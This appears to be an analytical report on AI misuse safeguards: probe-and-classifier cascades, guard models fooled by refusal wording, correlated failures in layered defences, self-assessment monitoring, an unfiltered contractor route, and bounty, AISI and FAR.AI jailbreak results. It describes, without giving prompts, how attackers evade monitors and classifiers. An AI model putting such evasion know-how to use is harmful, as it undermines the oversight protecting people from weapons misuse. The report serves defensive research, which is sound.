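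In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, which is 57% less than running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute, so reducing its compute by a given percentage saves more than reducing escalations by the same percentage.

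Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one only leads to a second check, which the user never notices. Misses must be rare, because a harmful exchange that gets past the first stage never reaches the better classifier. If, for example, the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their earlier red-teaming.

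Google DeepMind's version uses two thresholds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) let low-scoring requests through, blocked high-scoring ones immediately and sent only those in between to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, though the margins of error were wide.

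### Reading the model's internal activations

The cheapest first stage reuses work that the main model has already done. A linear probe takes the model's internal activations, the same lists of numbers in which researchers found directions for harmfulness and refusal. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are the probe's learned parameters, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. No second model has to process the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

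A basic probe makes too many mistakes, and two changes to its training are meant to reduce them. The first averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm. The second addresses a problem with labels that apply to whole conversations. A conversation that ends harmfully may begin with several paragraphs of ordinary chemistry, and standard training would penalise the probe for correctly treating those paragraphs as harmless.

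The revised training weights each position in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's averaged score before conversion to a probability and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions with low scores therefore have very little effect on training. A high score in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, which is appropriate because a single false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

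On about 7,000 exchanges saved from human red-teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. That nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either one alone.

Anthropic's production system combines these parts. A probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives about 0.055 units of compute per exchange, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of the same size.

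Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can influence what a model writes more easily than its internal activations. But when Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect cyberattacks from the user's prompt alone, the simplest one, which averaged its scores over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts.

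Averaging a probe's scores over a whole prompt can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose that 100 of a prompt's 100,000 tokens are harmful and score +10, while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.99, which looks harmless. The researchers' preferred probe instead averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which in this example would be +10. It missed only 3% of the long-prompt attacks. But using the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many places where the score could be wrongly high. One probe of this general type flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

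The preferred probe still missed 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten to hide their purpose, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues concluded that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Their probes had to classify a prompt before the model answered it, which is harder than classifying a full exchange, so these figures do not apply directly to Anthropic's system.

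### Choosing the threshold

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then tried many combinations of blocking thresholds for their two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On one set of real multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate.

Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the error rates. They gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5. The false-positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of only 2, because the researchers considered occasional mistakes there acceptable.

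False positives are weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks because attacks are so rare. The effect of this rarity is starker in a large service. Suppose a hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It therefore stops 95 harmful conversations and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones.

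| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Allowed | 5 | about 9,994,900 |

Only about one block in 54 is correct, even though the classifier judges 99.95% of conversations correctly. A block by itself is therefore weak evidence that a user meant harm.

Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold, so that the classifier catches 99 of the 100 harmful conversations but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops four more harmful conversations and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones. This would clearly not be worthwhile for insults or spam, but it could be if one of the four conversations would have helped someone make a biological weapon, which is the reasoning behind a safety margin.

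A wide safety margin can catch plainly harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" shortly after its launch, the system switched to a weaker model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

The average false-positive rate also understates how often a working chemist would be wrongly blocked. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals across ordinary traffic, but they blocked an additional 3.4% of users' chemistry questions. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge exam and 26% of those in a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is the smaller classifiers' limited ability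 to interpret advanced chemistry.

Better training can reduce both kinds of error, so a wider safety margin need not increase blocking overall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, reports that the company chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the new model is more capable. Fable 5.1's improved safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

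Retraining can also increase false positives, especially when a developer is responding to a particular attack. After Amazon's researchers reported their bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### When a classifier learns the wrong cue

A classifier learns to separate harmful examples from harmless ones using any difference that works in training, even a misleading one. Guard models are ready-made classifiers that developers can place around a language model. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) found that many guard models, including several widely used ones, treat refusal-like wording as a sign that an answer is safe.

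To train classifiers, developers often collect safe answers from models with refusal training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and unsafe answers from models without it, which comply. In WildGuardMix, a popular training set, 10,651 of the responses to harmful prompts were refusals, and all of them were labeled harmless. A classifier trained on this data can do well by checking whether an answer sounds like a refusal, without examining the rest.

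To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues took harmful answers and added a sentence of refusal, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They did this with three different refusals and counted how often at least one of them changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that were not refusals. These are the results for the five guards whose training data the researchers could examine:

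| Guard model | Verdicts changed by a refusal | Verdicts changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all the harmful answers in the test, including those that a guard had missed before the refusal was added. WildGuard had correctly classified 67.4% of all the harmful answers, so adding a refusal reversed more than half of those correct verdicts. Refusals placed in the middle or at the end of an answer also changed verdicts. On a second test set, a refusal at the end changed WildGuard's verdict on 59% of the harmful answers.

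The two Nemotron guards were barely affected. They were trained on data from Aegis2, which includes 5,200 safe answers added to make the responses more varied, such as by explaining the danger or offering a different kind of help. As a result, the safe answers do not all sound like refusals. The guards also differ in other respects, so the comparison does not prove that the data made the difference. But that explanation fits the results for the other three guards, which were all trained on sets where refusals were almost always harmless.

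Without retraining the guards, Feng and colleagues weakened the shortcut by switching off the internal components most closely linked to it. These made up at most 8.6% of the components they considered in any guard. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy on unaltered answers stayed about the same. The repair was incomplete for some guards, and the smaller GuardReasoner still changed its verdict on 11.7% of the harmful answers.

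Collecting more examples in the same way would not fix the problem, because they would repeat the pattern. The training data has to include safe answers that do not sound like refusals and harmful answers that do. Sharma and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by using one model without trained refusals to write both safe and harmful answers, then removing any remaining refusals. The classifier should therefore learn little from refusal wording, although Feng and colleagues did not test Anthropic's system. The issue is becoming more important as developers adopt safe-completion training, because a model trained this way may decline part of a request and help with the rest. A classifier then has to judge whether that help is safe.

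## How layers combine and what they leave uncovered

Refusal training and classifiers each miss some harmful requests, so developers use them together and add further checks after the conversation. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains it with the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only if the holes in every slice line up. Outside testers also recommend several layers. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers without saying how much each one helps.

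### The arithmetic of two layers

If one layer lets through 10% of attacks and a second lets through 5%, the pair lets through 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05) when their failures are independent. But if every attack that gets past the second layer also gets past the first, the pair lets through 5%, so the first layer adds no protection.

Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that judge the same input:

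share let through = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each layer lets through alone, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. For the two layers above, the results are:

| Correlation between failures | Attacks that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible for these two layers) | 5% |

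Even a weak correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the share that gets through. A second layer helps if it stops something the first one misses, but it may help much less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Layers can also stop more than independent layers would if each is strong where the other is weak. Anthropic averages the scores of its probe and its separate classifier because they differ in this way.

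Layers whose errors are correlated produce fewer false positives in total. A harmless request has to pass every layer, so if two layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1% when their mistakes overlap completely and 2% when they never overlap. Adding layers with different weaknesses therefore catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

### Why layers fail together

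The safeguards around a language model often have a lot in common. A developer may build its classifier from the same family of models as the chatbot and train it on examples written by another of its models. A probe reads the chatbot's activations. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that an input that pushes a model away from its usual refusals may also confuse other safeguards that depend on that model's behaviour.

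Shared training data can have the same effect. Feng and colleagues found that several guard models had learned to treat refusal-like wording as a sign of safety, so stacking two of them would do little to correct that mistake. Buying the second layer from another company may not help much either. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier research in which models from different vendors usually agreed when both were wrong.

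Layered defenses are weaker against attackers than against accidents, because an accident gets through only when gaps in all the layers line up by chance, while an attacker can search for an input that gets through every layer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how much safeguards fail on the same requests. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open model with weak refusal training, and ran automated attacks on each safeguard separately, using 100 harmful requests. Among pairs that did not include the one guard model, the correlation between which requests got through each safeguard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

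Much of the correlation between the safeguards reflects differences in how easy the requests were to get answered, rather than shared weaknesses. These differences appeared even without safeguards. In a control experiment, two independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Once the researchers accounted for this, the average correlation between the safeguards fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

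The failures were therefore not independent, but the experiment could not show that similarities between the safeguards caused this. The correlations also can't be used in the formula above, because each safeguard was tested on different prompts, tailored to it. The researchers also attacked assembled stacks to find out what a developer would face in practice. Wherever the comparison was precise enough, more attacks got through than predicted from the results for the separate layers. The assembled stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%.

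The number of layers was a poor predictor of protection. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, one other safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the remaining five made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, using a thirtieth of the search effort. The values of p₁ and p₂ therefore depend on the attack. Vicuna is far weaker than current commercial models and several of the safeguards were simple, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a production system would perform.

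### Review after the conversation

Checks that run after an answer can use evidence that a live classifier does not have. For example, someone may split a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, and the pattern appears only when an analyst looks at the whole account. The layers in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report include real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response to newly found jailbreaks.

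When reviewers confirm misuse, the provider usually bans the account first. After finding one cybercrime operation, Anthropic (2025) banned the accounts, built a classifier tailored to that activity, introduced a new detection method and gave technical details to the authorities. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware.

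An Associated Press story carried by WDBO describes later cases in which unnamed actors tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. The investigation it reports, which covered December 2025 to August 2026, also found spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups among the users. These are only the cases Anthropic detected, so they don't show how many it missed.

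Reported jailbreaks need a different response, because banning the person who found one leaves the technique working for everyone else. The developer has to reproduce the technique, retrain a classifier on it and check that the new version does not block too much legitimate work. Anthropic runs a programme where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

All of this depends on having records to review, and Anthropic does not keep conversations from some business customers, who use Claude under zero-retention terms. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that in November the company opened a public beta of a tool for these customers that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

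### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Reviewing every conversation with a second large model is expensive. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude records whether the user made a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, whether it refused, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

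The method adds little computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the system still holds the intermediate results in memory. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at less than 2%. Users do not see the assessment, and it does not become part of the later conversation.

With the false-positive rate held at 1%, self-assessment on Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. More capable models did better. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the share caught at that false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

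Harmful conversations are so rare that even with a 1% false-positive rate, most flags are wrong, and there are more of them than people could read. So each night the system groups the day's flags by organisation and sends the accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team.

Self-assessment works much less well for blocking attacks live than for reviewing them offline. According to 凤凰网, live blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see when they had been caught and try again. Offline review gives them no such signal, and it has found serious misuse, including a single customer with more than 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

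The 78% figure measures how often self-assessment agrees with the stronger classifier's flags. Those flags are treated as the correct answers, so a harmful conversation that both detectors miss counts as harmless. Suppose the classifier flags 100 harmful conversations and self-assessment catches 78 of them. If both miss another 50, self-assessment has caught 78 of 150, or 52%. If both miss 300 instead, it has caught 78 of 400, or about 20%. The published figure would be 78% in either case.

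There is some reason to expect shared blind spots, because Claude learned the task from example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have learned that model's errors too. However, when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many conversations involving them. This suggests that Claude was not just memorising categories, although the test could count only harm that its labels covered.

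People could make a more independent check by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but harmful conversations are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. If 50 in every million unflagged conversations were harmful, someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier may understand less than the main model but is at least isolated from whatever got that model to comply. A jailbreak that gets Claude to answer may also get it to judge the answer safe, in which case refusal training and the later check would fail together.

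The correlation may be only partial. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that a model may have the information it needs to recognise a harmful answer but not use it while writing. Asking for an assessment afterwards may let Claude use that information. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so it does not always fail when they do. O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and separate controls that the model cannot override, which seems sensible given how hard it is to measure the misuse that both miss.

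### Traffic that no layer checks

The strength of a safeguard makes no difference to traffic that never reaches it. If u is the share of harmful requests that take an unfiltered route, and m is the share that the safeguards miss on the normal route, the total that gets through is

u + (1 − u) × m

With m at 0.5%, an unfiltered share u of 1% raises the total to about 1.5%. Perfecting the safeguards would lower the total only to 1%. Attackers who learn of an unfiltered route will prefer it, so u can be much larger for them than for ordinary users.

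Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a gap of this kind. Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to converse with its models and rate the answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges.

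Anthropic traced the problem to a setting intended only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. Because the traffic wasn't logged, it never reached later review, so a single mistake disabled both the blocking and review layers.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors on this route, and according to Anthropic many of those vendors could not have stopped even a "CB-1" threat actor, someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. The company thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

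Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, leaving 62. The result is reassuring, but it has the same limitation as self-assessment, since the search could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised as harmful.

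The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic rated its overall biological risk as low but not negligible, and that its main concern about the incident was that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The gap closed in April 2026, but restoring the classifiers on one route does not close gaps that the company has not found. thezvi also describes a smaller incident in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. thezvi argues that someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may well have avoided them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

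## What bug bounties and expert red teams found

Anthropic has paid skilled people to try to get past its classifiers in three large tests, only one of which produced a universal jailbreak. AISI, which has attacked systems from most of the leading companies, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. The two records are compatible because the testers had different skills, access and definitions of success.

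### Anthropic's three tests

The first test was a private bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws. It ran for two months on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten. They estimate that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, an average of about 16 hours each, but none found a universal jailbreak.

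The prototype also refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computing power, so it might not have been practical to deploy. The excess refusals make the result less impressive, because a filter can resist attacks by blocking almost anything related to its subject.

The second test was a public challenge. From 3 to 10 February 2025, participants tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, all of whom got past at least the first question. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total, an average of about 11 hours each.

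Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It judged that only one, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's technique borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the technique for some of the other questions. The other two entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

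The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned from an automated grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated the classifiers in response. The grader, a Claude model that compared each answer with one from an unguarded model, sometimes refused to grade. Anthropic estimates that fixing this would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

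The third test covered Anthropic's redesigned system, which combines a probe with a larger classifier. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, again with eight target questions. No attack drew out answers to all eight with detail comparable to an unguarded model's. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so excessive blocking does not explain this result, though it might explain the prototype's.

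### Why the results do not form a trend

In order, the three tests produced zero, one and zero universal jailbreaks. It would be easy to conclude that the classifiers got weaker and then stronger, but chance alone could explain the pattern. Suppose all three systems were equally robust, and testers found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, as in the public challenge. The chance of finding none in h hours would be

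P(none) = e^(−h / 3,700)

This gives a 44% chance of a zero result in the 3,000 hours of the private bounty and a 63% chance of one in the 1,700 hours spent on the redesigned system, so neither zero would be surprising.

The calculation also counts all hours and all successes equally, even though they were not equivalent. The private bounty required answers to ten questions about several kinds of weapon, and the public challenge required eight about one kind. In the test of the redesigned system, an attack that got vaguer answers to all eight questions would have counted as a failure. Even within the public challenge, the number of universal jailbreaks ranges from one to four, depending on how much a participant may adapt a technique before it stops being universal.

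The private bounty offered up to $15,000, while the public challenge began without prizes. Two days in, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

A test's length also affects its results, because participants learn as they go. If the public challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported no universal jailbreak for the same classifiers.

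### How long AISI's experts needed

AISI records how much expert time its own red team needs to find a universal jailbreak. Bounty figures instead include the hours of everyone who took part, most of whom failed. Safeguards that took 3,700 hours in a bounty and seven hours in an AISI test could therefore be equally strong.

AISI's best-known result is a roughly 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to circumvent safeguards between two systems released six months apart. The tester only had to find and apply a public technique on the earlier system, but the team had to develop a new one for the later system. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to do the same.

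The improvement came after several companies added layers of protection, including deliberative alignment at OpenAI and constitutional classifiers at Anthropic. But AISI does not name the two systems, and it found other large differences that had nothing to do with release dates. These are the approximate times that AISI and Davies, who leads its red team, have given:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
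|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, other harms compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | About 30 |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | About 10 |

If recent models from two companies can differ tenfold, part of the 40-fold increase may reflect which companies made the systems rather than six months of progress. The increase also applies only to biological misuse, and AISI saw much less improvement elsewhere. AISI suggests two reasons: some companies build extra monitoring for only one kind of misuse, and a subject with fewer harmless uses may be easier to guard without blocking legitimate work.

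### New results in 2026

UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026, mostly in tests of cybersecurity safeguards. In February, it announced an automated technique that generates them against the best-defended systems.

Some of AISI's other findings appear in OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April, AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. It succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks the model carried out over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final version worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

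GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI tested in June and July, did no better. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's hacking ability on public tests, unlike the attacks that had made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

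By contrast, the automated attacks described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's experts had much more information. They could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

Four private red-teaming firms also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for more than a month, and OpenAI says it addressed everything they found before launch. AISI expects further jailbreaks, so fixing the reported ones is not enough to call the system secure.

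The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, were better. Four private firms again tested the safeguards with inside information, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. To qualify, a technique had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies are meant to block and leave the model capable of doing the task. This is evidence of improvement, though OpenAI used slightly different criteria for GPT-5.6 Sol.

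OpenAI's own automated searches found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI also thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. The safeguards section of Astra's system card includes no jailbreak test by AISI, so it does not show whether the testers who got through the two earlier models' safeguards could also get through Astra's.

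### What hours of expert time can show

The number of hours experts spent does not support the conclusion that safeguards always fail, which AISI's record could suggest, or that they now work, which the results from Anthropic's bounties and Astra's private testers could suggest.

If AISI's experts got through one version of GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, others with the same skills, tools and access should need about that long at most. AISI's successes are enough to reject the claim that the safeguards it tested reliably stop experts. Bounty participants' long, unsuccessful searches on other systems don't establish a minimum effort for breaking them, or show that their safeguards reliably stop experts, because someone with a better idea might have succeeded in an hour.

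But AISI's successes do not show that safeguards fail against everyone, because its testers had help that ordinary attackers lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave government testers direct access to classifier scores and kept in daily contact with them during critical phases. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.) An ordinary attacker has to learn from blocked requests and may lose their account after repeated attempts. AISI's figures do not show how many hours these disadvantages would add.

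How much protection a few hours provide also depends on the attacker. Seven hours would hardly delay a state weapons programme, and a novice could use a published jailbreak. AISI's ten-minute attack used a public technique, so the ten minutes exclude the time its inventor spent finding it. How long a jailbreak keeps working therefore matters as much as how long it takes to discover, and developers can shorten its working life by finding and blocking it quickly.

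AISI argues that even imperfect safeguards can help, because if the most capable and widely used systems are hard to misuse, governments and companies have longer to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. This argument requires only that safeguards delay misuse. AISI's results are consistent with a delay, but we cannot tell how long it would last from the hours experts spent breaking the safeguards.

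Davies himself calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One problem is that it leaves out automated work, so a short period of expert time can involve a very large number of attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four AISI experts attacking a chatbot that had refused to help make a biological weapon. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them instructions.

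Attack times also depend on what the testers already know. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If two models tested a year apart take the same time to break, the safeguards may have improved as much as the attacks. The six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore don't necessarily mean that safeguards have weakened since the earlier system, which took seven. The tests also covered different subjects, with GPT-5.5 tested on cybersecurity and the earlier system on biology.

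Each published time is also a single observation, and another attempt could have taken much more or less time. Suppose, as a rough model, that success is equally likely in every minute of a search. One seven-hour search is then consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an average search time of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The 40-fold difference between two searches is consistent with a true ratio of average times anywhere from about 1 to more than 1,600. The exact ratio adds little to the best evidence of progress, which is that a public technique was enough for the earlier system, while AISI had to invent a new one for the later system.

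### Jailbreak claims made in public

People also announce jailbreaks on social media, where it can be difficult to tell what they have achieved. Davies explains that these posts can seem to contradict a company's own tests even when both are accurate. For example, a developer may protect a model heavily against biological misuse and report good results, and then someone posts a harmful answer on a less protected subject.

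The claim about Fable 5 in June 2026 was harder to assess. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said that a method using several AI agents had got the model to give useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The published evidence was several screenshots and what the hacker said was the model's system prompt.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general, public information. The first claim is plausible because the system passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said that the method had made the model continue after refusing, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious risks. A wider review of recent use found no case of anyone bypassing the safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content.

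The claim remains unproven. Nobody else can repeat the attack from screenshots, and Anthropic's review could find only what the company recognised as dangerous. Anthropic concedes in its reply that users can sometimes talk the model out of a refusal, which leaves the classifiers to stop anything seriously harmful. A reproducible report is much more useful, as the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 was to Anthropic.

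Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable channel for telling AI companies about jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix the ones they learn of. Existing programmes can be narrow. OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, for example, accepts universal jailbreaks only from researchers it has invited or selected from applicants. If other researchers keep their findings to themselves, public claims will be a poor guide to how many working jailbreaks exist.

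## What automated tests say a bypass costs

Expert red-teaming is slow, and its results depend on who takes part. An automated test can run the same attacks on several companies' models and measure what a successful attack costs. The most detailed public example is the AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026 by FAR.AI, a research non-profit. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for less than $300 on two of the four flagship models it lists, and found none on the other two.

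### How FAR.AI ran the test

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests for information that would be dangerous whatever the stated reason. The other half are less technical and openly harmful. Two outside experts rated each technical goal, partly to exclude requests with a legitimate use. The experts agreed with each other less often about chemistry and explosives, where industry and teaching use some of the same procedures.

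The team prepared 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. It drew 1,000 at random from a pool of more than 100 million possibilities, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Trying every candidate on every goal would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team screened them in three stages:

| Stage | Goals per domain | Share of goals on which the candidate must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
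| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A candidate advances separately in each domain, so it can fail in biology and continue in cyber. It counts as universal if, in at least one domain, it passes the third stage by succeeding on at least 54 of 72 goals. The first stage takes 60,000 attempts per model and rejects few good candidates. A candidate that works on exactly 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of the first eight.

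As a baseline, the researchers also sent each goal to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, complied at least once with 15 of the 360 goals. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each complied with one, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Repeating a request therefore explains very little of the jailbreaks' success.

### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
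|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200, if one can be found this way |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200, if one can be found this way |

Each of the first two prices is the cost of the search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Both include the fees for using the models but not the labour of building the tools.

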